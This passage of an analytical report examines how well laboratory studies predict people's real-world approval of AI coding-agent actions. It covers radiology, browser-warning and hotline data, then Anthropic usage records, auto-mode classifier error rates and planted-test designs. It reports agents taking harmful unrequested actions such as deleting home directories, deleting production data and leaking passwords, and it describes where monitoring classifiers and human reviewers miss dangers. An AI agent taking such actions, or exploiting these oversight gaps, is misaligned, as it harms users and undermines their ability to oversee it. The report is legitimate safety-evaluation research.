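In 1982 Blaauw compared a simulator with an instrumented car on the road. Drivers' control of speed showed both absolute and relative validity, but their control of the car's sideways position showed only relative validity because they couldn't feel sideways movement in the simulator. *Driving simulator validity*, a survey of later comparisons, reports that mid-level simulators generally achieve absolute validity for the choice of route but only relative validity for speed. Validity therefore depends on both the measure and the simulator. An approval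 study might likewise give an accurate estimate of how long people take to decide but an inaccurate one of how many dangerous actions they catch.

### Radiologists who did better at work

Mammography allows unusually close comparisons between the laboratory and the clinic, because clinics keep both the images and the original decisions. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms in a laboratory that they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with mammograms that none of the nine had read before. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (P < 0.01).

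Radiologists use "sensitivity" to mean the share of cancers a reader catches (the catch rate), not d′. "Specificity" is the share of healthy cases she does not flag. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) reports that both averages were higher in the clinic than in the laboratory. A change of threshold alone can't explain that, because it would have raised one average and lowered the other. The radiologists seem to have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic.

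Boone and colleagues found only two other studies that compared doctors' laboratory readings with their readings at work, one with 27 readers of mammograms and one with two readers of ultrasounds. In both, the doctors did better at work. This surprised the reviewers, since many people in the field expect better results in a laboratory, where there is more disease to find and less pressure. They suggest that laboratory readers may try less hard because no patient depends on them, may lack information about the patient, or may be tired from fitting the study around their normal duties.

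Missing information could explain much of the gap. In the ultrasound study, laboratory performance improved significantly once the readers had the clinical details. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in the study by Gur and colleagues had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Readers in the other mammography study had extra images in the clinic. Similarly, an approver at work can get information that a participant can't, by opening the folder or asking a colleague what it is for.

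The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues, however, missed more of the planted cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

### Re-reading one's own cases

Soh and colleagues tried to remove the differences in information. They gave each of ten expert readers a test set of 200 cases from their own past work. Five read their set twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, with each woman's earlier mammograms available both times. The other five read theirs in the laboratory without the earlier images.

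The researchers measured agreement between the old decisions and the new ones with a coefficient called Kendall's W. A further five readers judged one set twice under identical conditions, to show how far people agree with themselves. W can run from 0 to 1, but when there are only two readings it equals 0.5 if they are unrelated. The last column converts it to an ordinary rank correlation, 2W − 1:

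| Readings compared | W | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Real work and a test set in the clinic | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Real work and a test set in the laboratory | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Real work and a test set in the laboratory, without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| The same test set twice in identical conditions | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Readers' test decisions matched their earlier decisions at work almost as closely as they matched their own decisions on a repeated test, so moving from work to a test made readers only slightly more inconsistent than usual. The room they read in made no visible difference. *Radiologist Self-training* also found no significant overall difference between 325 test readings at workshops and 237 at radiologists' own workplaces, although it did not assign radiologists to locations at random. For approval studies, this suggests that having participants do the same fake task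 at home would not make it much more like work.

High agreement doesn't establish absolute validity, though, because a reader who becomes slightly more suspicious of every case will catch more cancers while still ranking the cases in the same order. Soh and colleagues found that sensitivity tended to be higher in the tests than in the clinic, but not significantly. They considered whether clinic readers had been more reluctant to recall women for follow-up because Australian standards ask them to keep recalls low. In that case, false alarms should also have been more frequent in the tests, but they weren't.

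A simpler explanation is how the researchers chose the cases. They meant each set to include ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that she had missed, which fixed her clinical catch rate at 50%. Five sets had fewer missed cancers because the readers hadn't missed enough. Suppose a reader had an 80% chance of catching each of these cancers whenever she read the case. On re-reading the 20, she would catch about 16, and her rate would rise from 50% to 80% with no change in care or skill. Some missed cancers are hard to see, so the true effect would be smaller, but it would still be in the direction that the researchers observed. Researchers who take wrongly approved actions from a company's incident log and replay them in a laboratory would make the same mistake, and their participants would look more careful than people at work.

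### When the cases change, so does the sign

Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance…*, gave 83 radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared the results with clinical records in two ways:

| Comparison | Sensitivity: test / clinic | Specificity: test / clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologists' test results and their own clinical records | 69% / 87% | 74% / 91% |
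| The same mammograms, in the test and when first read | 72–83% / 73–83% | 62–69% / 47–62% |

In the first row, radiologists do much worse on the test. In the second, they catch about as many cancers and raise fewer false alarms, significantly fewer on two of the five test sets. The first row compares results on different mammograms and uses different definitions of a correct answer, since the test counted an expert panel's judgment and the clinical record counted only confirmed cancer. The second row has a different weakness, because radiologists outside the study had done 80% of the original readings. An approval study would have the same problem if it compared participants' catch rate on commands planted by the designer with users' catch rate on whatever their agents did.

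Miglioretti and colleagues also asked whether radiologists who did well on the test did well at work. Across all the test sets, the rank correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was distinguishable from zero. For sensitivity, it reached 0.46 on the test sets with fewer but harder-to-see cancers. Noise lowers these figures. The average radiologist's clinical sensitivity was based on only 26 cancers, so its standard error was nearly seven percentage points. Even so, a company should hesitate to pick its approvers by their scores on a short test, and a test full of obvious dangers would probably be the least useful.

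### Browser warnings in millions of real sessions

A browser warning resembles an approval prompt more closely than a mammogram does, because it interrupts someone who wants to do something else. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million warnings. Users ignored 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, and users ignored 33% of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

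Akhawe and Felt list two earlier laboratory studies of slightly older versions of Firefox's certificate warning. In one, 55% to 60% of participants ignored the warning, and in the other, 80% did. These rates are 22 to 47 points higher than in real use. The older warnings had the same layout as the 2013 version but different wording, which could explain some of the gap. Akhawe and Felt attribute another part to the laboratory, citing the study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, in which 46% of participants said they had ignored the warning because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. People want to finish tasks at home too, so that figure probably overstates the laboratory's effect.

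The same laboratory rates look about right, however, when compared with Chrome's 70%. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues investigated why the two browsers differed so much in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*. They showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning during ordinary browsing. Users ignored the copy 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning, so design accounted for about 12 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, where 15% of Firefox users turn back, which could account for another eight points.

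That leaves a gap of 17 to 25 points between two groups of real users who faced nearly the same warning. The users may have differed, but the counts also differed because Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turns back from one site and visits a second site nine times despite the warning has ignored 50% of her warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which removed warnings that people would probably have obeyed.

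Researchers who ask whether a laboratory result matches real use therefore have to specify which real use they mean. The laboratory's 55% for Firefox's warning is 22 percentage points too high for Firefox users but almost exactly right for Chrome users who saw the copy. An approval study could likewise be accurate for one company's developers and far off for another's.

Ignoring a certificate warning is also not always a mistake, because badly configured websites trigger many of them. In the laboratory, the warning appeared on sites that participants had been sent to, such as their bank's. At home, people know the sites they visit. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues used Chrome's records in *Your Reputation Precedes You* to study how browsing history affects whether people heed warnings about malicious software. Some people who look careless in the records may have ignored a warning because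 they knew something that laboratory participants didn't.

In one comparison, people looked more careful in the laboratory than in real use. In a study that Akhawe and Felt describe, none of the participants who saw Firefox's warning about a fake website gave away their details, whereas real users clicked through a later version of that warning 9% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the design had changed and people who click through a warning do not necessarily hand over a password.

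### Overriding a faulty risk score

Laboratory studies of automation bias suggest that people follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In the flight simulation Skitka describes, students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. A software fault made it possible to see how experienced staff respond to wrong advice about real families.

In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave staff on its child-welfare hotline a tool that rates the risk to the children in each case from 1 to 20. The staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool labels an investigation mandatory when it predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override that label. The county later discovered that the tool had been using some wrong inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for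 Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of the cases given that label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited, so staff seem to have chosen the extra investigations well.

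The staff did not follow the tool blindly, but they were not very selective in overriding the mandatory label. They overrode 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, they overrode about 32% of the right ones, which corresponds to a d′ of only 0.3. This measure may be unfair to them, because the score covers only part of what matters, and overriding a correct score can be the right decision.

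The staff followed 57% of the wrong labels and the students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The difference is small and the baselines differ, so this is not enough to conclude that people resist bad advice better at work than in the laboratory. Staff investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after the tool arrived, so they would have investigated many of the wrongly labelled families anyway. The students, however, had reliable instruments to check the aid against.

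De-Arteaga and colleagues had no laboratory group, so they could not measure the effect of the setting. They suggest that staff did well because they could still see the original records and had learned the job without a score. They also note that laboratory research has found the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a good tool after seeing it make mistakes. Most of that research concerns predictions about the future, as the hotline's decisions do. The staff's behaviour therefore contradicts only some of the laboratory findings.

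### No constant sign

The table lists what changed in each comparison besides the move between laboratory and work:

| Comparison | Where people did better | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| *The "laboratory" effect* | At work | About 25% of laboratory cases had cancer, far more than in the clinic; computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic |
| Evans and colleagues | In the laboratory | Prevalence rose from 1% to 50%; all cases in one sitting |
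| Soh and colleagues | In the tests, but not significantly | Researchers chose cases by the clinical result; one to five years passed |
| Miglioretti and colleagues, same mammograms | In the test, through fewer false alarms | Mostly different radiologists; scanned films on ordinary computers |
| Firefox certificate warnings | In real use | Wording, users and websites; false alarms; saved exceptions |
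| Hotline staff and Skitka's students | At work, slightly | The task, the people, their training and the cost of overriding |

Even among radiologists looking for the same disease, performance is sometimes better in the laboratory than at work and sometimes worse. *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, an editorial from Gur's research group, argues that radiologists may behave differently in a laboratory in ways that researchers can't predict. A company therefore can't correct a catch rate measured in the laboratory by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

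Studies differ on whether people perform better in the laboratory or at work, but they more consistently find larger differences between people in the laboratory. In *The "laboratory" effect*, radiologists differed more from one another in the laboratory than in the clinic. In Miglioretti's study, radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 42% to 90% on the test but from 65% to 100% at work. Experienced and inexperienced drivers also differed more in Blaauw's simulator than in the real car. The setting may not be the cause, because short tests exaggerate such differences by chance and rates near 100% leave little room to differ. Still, an approval study with few planted actions will probably overstate how much approvers differ.

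### When a laboratory can rank two screens

A laboratory study can get the catch rates wrong and still identify the better of two approval screens. In the signal detection model, the catch rate depends only on the difference between sensitivity and threshold, d′ − t. If moving from the laboratory to work changes that difference by the same amount for both screens, their order stays the same, however large the change. The order reverses only if the move reduces the better screen's d′ − t, relative to the other's, by more than its lead in the laboratory.

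In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best screen led the conventional prompt by 0.83 on this scale. The table sets their laboratory result beside two invented workplaces:

| Setting | Conventional prompt | Best screen |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45% | 76% |
| Work, with the threshold 1 higher on both screens | 13% | 38% |
| The same, but hurried users skim the longer screen and lose 1.2 in d′ | 13% | 7% |

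In the second row the levels are badly wrong but the order holds. In the last row the order reverses, because the better screen relies on patience that people had in the laboratory and lack at work. Before trusting a ranking, researchers should ask whether the winning screen's advantage depends on something people lack at work. Laboratory results are riskier to rely on for a screen that takes half a minute to read than for one that shows at a glance which file the agent will delete. Researchers can test a ranking by repeating the comparison under time pressure, with fewer dangerous requests, or after 50 harmless prompts. If the same screen wins each time, it will probably win at work.

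The lead also has to be large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt list, Sunshine and colleagues found that 55% of participants ignored Firefox's warning on a bank's website and 90% ignored Internet Explorer's. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the study with a more representative sample and a slightly newer Firefox, 80% ignored Firefox's warning and 72% ignored Internet Explorer's. Two laboratories using similar methods thus got opposite results about which warning was better, before anyone had compared either result with real use.

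Promising ideas can also fail outside the laboratory. Earlier studies had found that people behave more considerately near pictures of watching eyes, so Felt and colleagues added faces to Chrome's warning. A picture of a policeman made no improvement, and one of a criminal lowered the share of ignored warnings by only 1.4 percentage points. The earlier studies concerned social behaviour rather than security, which may be why the faces had so little effect.

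Relative validity is enough for choosing between two screens that take equally long to read. If the better screen takes twice as long, the company also needs to know how many more dangerous actions it will stop at work. Relative validity is also not enough for comparing people with a classifier. People's performance on both screens may rise or fall together when they move from the laboratory to work, but a classifier that receives the same commands performs the same in both places. Anthropic's comparison of 13.6% with 89% therefore depends on the level of the human catch rate, the result a laboratory is least likely to get right.

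## Long field deployments and usage records

A company that doubts a laboratory's catch rate can study how people use its product instead. Users work on their own projects, lose real files when they approve the wrong deletion, and see dangerous requests only as often as their agents make them. The records can also cover months, long enough for habituation and learned trust to develop. But misses are hard to count in usage records because they look like any other approval, and nobody knows how many dangerous requests users saw. Laboratory researchers can count misses because they wrote the dangerous commands themselves.

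If π is the prevalence, c the catch rate and f the false refusal rate, the share of requests that users refuse is

r = πc + (1 − π)f.

The only one of these rates a company can read from its logs is the overall refusal rate, r, which was 3% for Anthropic in August 2026, when 97% of requests were approved. Even researchers who knew exactly how common dangerous requests were would need an extremely precise false refusal rate to calculate the catch rate, c. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, an error of five false refusals per million safe requests changes the calculated catch rate by five percentage points.

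Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. An earlier Anthropic article reported a rate of 93%, so refusals seem to have fallen by more than half. Users may have grown careless, or the agent may have made fewer requests that they disliked. New users may also have joined, and the two figures may have been calculated differently. The 39% rejection rate for plans is no easier to interpret.

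Usage records also leave it unclear whether an automatic reviewer's denials were correct. Gusto, a technology company, found at least one auto mode denial in about 10% of its session transcripts, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test, and at that rate a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

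### Actions that never reach a person

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a script can do almost anything. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of the rule-writers, about 24% of active users have a very broad rule.

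At some point, 62% of users had bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Similarly, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used its coding agent, Codex, let it run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works.

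The catch rate covers only the actions that approvers see. If no other safeguard intervenes, the share of all dangerous actions that people stop is

share shown to an approver × catch rate.

If a developer's rules let 60% of dangerous requests through without her seeing them, and she catches half of the rest, she stops only 20% of the total. Most approval studies don't let participants write such rules, so they measure only how often participants catch the dangerous requests they see.

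Standing rules also distort the approval rate. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 prompts and refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97%. She then writes a rule for 600 routine commands that she always approved. If she makes the same decisions about the other 400, her approval rate falls to 92.5%, which makes her look more careful.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm directly. In May and June 2026, it took Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

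Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. The data cover real damage in real projects, which none of the four agent studies compared earlier did. It is much harder to establish whether the reviewing caused the difference.

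Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the pipeline flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the automatic ones. That would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. The ranking reverses whenever the pipeline flags automatic sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. It might do so because more happens in automatic sessions, since Anthropic says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

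The comparison also depends on what triggers a flag. If the pipeline flags dangerous attempts whether or not they succeed, a better reviewer in auto mode would lower the share of harm there. If it flags only sessions in which something seems to have gone wrong, the comparison leaves out successful blocks, and neither percentage measures how much the reviewers stopped. Anthropic has not published what triggers a flag or how many sessions were flagged.

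The most serious problem is probably that users chose which mode to use. Auto mode was not yet the default, and people had reasons to avoid it for risky work. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro does the same when the agent's work affects other teams. Comparisons of medical treatments have a similar problem, because the sickest patients often get the strongest drug.

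Here are invented counts that reproduce Anthropic's percentages even though auto mode is worse at both kinds of work:

| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Production systems | 59 of 590 (10%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Other work | 4 of 410 (1.0%) | 19 of 960 (2.0%) |
| All | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The split would have to be extreme to produce this result, with 59% of the manual sessions on production systems and only 4% of the automatic ones. Milder sorting would explain part of the gap. If production work were the whole explanation, the gap should also narrow when milder harm counts, because people make small mistakes in every kind of project. Anthropic says the gap held at every level, which is some evidence that production work isn't the whole explanation, but it gives no figures for the other levels.

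Sorting could also have made auto mode look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues found that how much autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities, and that developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. So the people who chose auto mode may have been the ones who would have reviewed badly. If so, they would have seen more harm under manual approval than the people who stayed with it.

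Manual sessions also do not test only human review. If a user has a broad rule allowing Python, Python scripts can run without a prompt even in manual mode. Auto mode ignores such rules and sends those commands to the classifier. Some of the harm behind the 6.3% may therefore come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. That would be a reason to restrict the rules, but it would not show that people read prompts badly.

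The figures cover only accounts that opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic gave this choice to users of its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they use Claude Code, but not to customers under its commercial terms, so the sample probably consists mostly of individual subscribers. People who handle confidential code have a reason to decline, and they may also be more careful at an approval gate. This selection affects the levels, 6.3% and 2.4%, more obviously than the difference between them.

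Finally, a model did the grading, and severity is hard to grade. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a model label 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something a coding agent had done. On a sample of 100, the model matched the experts' agreed label for the severity of damage only 64% of the time, and two human experts had agreed with each other 71% of the time. (Anthropic's grader was a different model with a different scale.)

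Random grading errors would tend to make a difference look smaller. If a grader recognises 80% of the seriously harmful sessions and wrongly marks 2% of the others, measured rates of 6.3% and 2.4% correspond to true rates of 5.5% and 0.5%. Manual sessions would then be 11 times as likely to contain serious harm, rather than the measured 2.6 times.

A more worrying possibility is that the grading model makes the same errors as the classifier. Anthropic examined its classifier's misses and found that it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A grading model that made this error would score those actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. It might also count a click on "approve" as a request, which would remove actions from the 6.3%. People who grade a sample without knowing the mode could determine which error is larger.

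Anthropic could avoid self-selection by randomly assigning each new user one of the two defaults, then comparing everyone by the default they received, even those who later changed it. Until someone does this, the flagged sessions support auto mode only weakly. They agree with the study of paid testers, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate for either kind of review.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

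Usage records are better suited to showing how people change the way they supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

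Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The number of recorded approvals can therefore be a poor measure of how much a user checks. A developer who clicks through 100 prompts at two seconds each has 100 reviews on record, but may well have checked less than a developer with none who watches the agent and reads all its changes at the end.

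Watching an agent is a better substitute for approving each of its actions when the user can undo them. Anthropic had Claude judge nearly a million agent actions from customers who build on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. For the rest, correcting the agent a minute later may be nearly as good as refusing the action. But if the agent has already leaked a password, interrupting it is too late. Watching could therefore work well for most mistakes but badly for the irreversible ones that approval gates exist to stop.

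The interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions, though. Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was adding technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some corrections may have done so. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Part of the rise in automatic approval, it adds, may come from people adjusting a product that asks about every action by default.

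The averages also don't show that any particular person changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Few casual users can have done that. Suppose that 30% of new users are enthusiasts who approve everything automatically in 45% of their sessions, and that the others do so in 10%. The average for new users is then about 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 45%, even though nobody has changed. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from individuals changing their behavior.

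People who stop reviewing are also no longer counted in the approval rate. If 50 careful users refuse 5% of prompts and 50 careless ones refuse 1%, with 1,000 prompts each, together they approve 97%. If the careless users then switch to bypassing all prompts, the approval rate falls to 95%. This looks like an improvement, but half of the requests now go ahead without review. Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers has a related gap, because it could follow only people who kept reviewing.

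Researchers can calculate how much the missing people might matter. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that publishes their coding sessions. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. A model gave the sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, but abandoned sessions may be missing from the data. If these missing sessions made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 51.2. The same calculation works for catch rates. If reviewers catch half of the dangerous requests they see, and 30% of all dangerous requests go to people who no longer review anything, the overall catch rate is 35%.

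### What incident reports add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of what agents did to users' files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", users' name for running an agent without any approvals. Of the reports, 205 come from GitHub issue trackers and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers class 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

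Failures in user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge, so six reports involve both. In most of these cases nobody was reading the prompts, so a study that measures only how well people read prompts would miss the most common way review failed.

Evaluation designers can also use the reports to choose which dangers to test. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads that symbol as the home directory. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the incidents and attacks involved harm outside the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was unrecoverable. A designer who planted only deletions inside the project would leave out much of the harm users experience.

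Incident reports cannot give a catch rate. People rarely post about commands they refused, so the catches are missing, and nobody knows how many dangerous actions caused unreported harm. Unnoticed harm is also underrepresented, because someone who doesn't know that their agent leaked a password usually has nothing to report. In 83% of the reports where the researchers could tell, the user noticed immediately, and the 8% in which the user never noticed came from security researchers.

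Comparing the reports with usage records doesn't show how much riskier it is to bypass prompts than to answer them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed. These shares are similar, but the reports cover 13 products over two years, some describe no harm, and sessions without prompts may be longer or involve throwaway projects. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show which is safer either, since nobody has divided them by the amount of use.

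### Nearly four million prompts

Measuring a catch rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 384 decisions on dangerous requests, or about 181 if the true rate is close to 13.6%. Researchers who rely on natural prevalence have to wait for those requests to turn up. The last column assumes 100 prompts a day and 220 working days a year:

| Prevalence | Prompts needed for 384 dangerous requests | Years of work by one developer |
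|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 38,400 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 384,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.84 million | 175 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38.4 million | 1,750 |

No one knows which row is right, partly because it depends on what counts as dangerous. In the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, 11 episodes did hard-to-reverse damage to a system. Including easily reversed damage raises the count to 1,372. If a session averages 100 actions, close to the average in *SWE-chat*, these counts equal about one action in 190,000 and one in 1,500. Both leave out harm that developers never mentioned to the agent, as well as dangerous actions that did no damage. One in 10,000 is therefore only an illustration, but a reasonable one because it falls between these two rates.

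A company with a popular agent could collect 3.84 million prompts quickly, but finding the 384 dangerous ones is harder. At 30 seconds a prompt, one person would need 32,000 hours, about 16 working years, to label them all, and a second person would have to repeat the work to check the labels.

Using a classifier to narrow the search introduces its own bias. In its earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real oversteps and blocked 0.4% of ordinary traffic. A classifier with those error rates would flag about 319 of the dangerous prompts and 15,400 safe ones. People could check 15,700 prompts, but the 65 dangerous prompts that the classifier missed probably look innocent to users as well. If users refuse half of the 319 and a tenth of the 65, the measured catch rate is 50% and the true one is 43%. The missing 65 would be very hard to find, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged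 prompts would have only about a one-in-six chance of containing any of them.

Relying on users to identify dangerous actions inflates the catch rate, the share of those actions that users refuse, because it leaves out the ones they approved and nobody noticed. Anthropic assembled its 52 real cases of overstepping from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The company used them to test its classifier, but a catch rate calculated from them would be far too high. Suppose users refuse 40 of 100 dangerous actions, and someone later notices 10 of the 60 they approved. The collection then holds 50 cases, 40 of them refused, so the catch rate appears to be 80% instead of 40%.

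Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also found too few dangerous cases in real internal traffic, so they used that traffic to judge their automatic reviewer's usefulness and synthetic cases to test its safety. Planting dangerous requests among people's ordinary work is another way to know how many there are in total.

Labelling also conflicts with privacy. To decide whether a command was dangerous, a labeller has to know what the user asked for and what the files contained, which may include passwords or a client's code. In its autonomy study, Anthropic relied on Claude's classifications because privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), the public dataset TraceLab omits prompts, tool inputs and the agent's output, which protects developers but leaves labellers little evidence for judging an action. *SWE-chat* keeps the full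 logs, but only from developers willing to publish them, and *AgentLogs* argues that this biases it towards successful sessions.

Products also change during long studies. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline may have come from the user base doubling between January and mid-February, or from people returning to work after holiday hobby projects, but it could not separate the causes. In August the company made auto mode the default on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Researchers who wanted a separate catch rate for each of four versions in a year would need over 15 million prompts at a prevalence of one in 10,000. After August they would also be studying different people, because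 most users on those plans who still approve each action by hand have chosen to do so.

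## Planted tests at work and tasks with real consequences

Two designs fall between laboratory studies and usage records. In a planted test, an employer inserts a known dangerous request into people's ordinary work and blocks it. In a real-consequence task, study participants use their own project, accounts or money.

### How a planted test runs

At a company whose developers approve a coding agent's commands, a planted test could run like this:

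1. **Consent.** The company tells its developers that it will occasionally insert harmless tests over the coming year. It doesn't say when, or what they will look like. Anyone can opt out without their manager finding out.
2. **Insertion.** At a random moment weeks or months later, the software shows one developer a dangerous request that fits what the agent is doing. While the agent cleans up old branches, for example, it might appear to ask to delete one that a colleague still uses.
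3. **Interception.** The request exists only as text on the screen, so nothing runs whatever she decides. The agent's real request then appears as usual.
4. **Recording.** The software logs her decision, how long it took, and whether she tried to stop the command after approving it.
5. **Debriefing.** If she refuses, a message tells her at once that it was a test, so that she doesn't spend the afternoon investigating. If she approves, she hears about it privately when the study ends, or sooner if she raises an alarm.

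The interception has to be stricter than in a laboratory. Anthropic's study changed only the text of a prompt, which was safe because the testers had no files of their own to lose. At work, a developer who approved the planted text would also approve the real command behind it without seeing it. The software therefore has to discard her answer and ask again, this time showing the real command.

A planted test also provides both rates needed to calculate sensitivity (d′). Nearly all of an agent's ordinary requests are safe, so the share that people refuse is close to their false refusal rate. If developers refuse 25% of planted requests and 3% of ordinary ones, their d′ is about 1.2. But many ordinary refusals will be changes of mind. If only one in three reflects suspicion, d′ is closer to 1.7.

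### Fake guns and fake phishing emails

Airports have used planted tests for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described Threat Image Projection, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce at security checkpoints. The system adds fake images of guns and other weapons to X-ray pictures of passengers' bags throughout a shift and records how the screener responds. Many airports now use it.

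Airports want these tests to change behaviour as well as measure it, since the extra targets and the feedback should keep screeners alert. The catch rate therefore applies to screeners who regularly face tests. That suits an airport, where the tests never stop, but it would mislead a company that ran tests for a month to learn how its developers behave the rest of the year.

The largest planted tests outside airports involve phishing, in which attackers use email to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent fake phishing emails to a random sample of its staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a similar programme at a large Californian healthcare organisation.

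| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employees tested | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | Eight monthly rounds in 2023 |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Share of emails that people fell for | 5.7% | About 12.7% |
| People who fell for at least one | 32% | 56% |
| Effect of a training page shown after a mistake | More clicks (3,593 with it, 3,087 without) | Failure rate 1.7 points lower |

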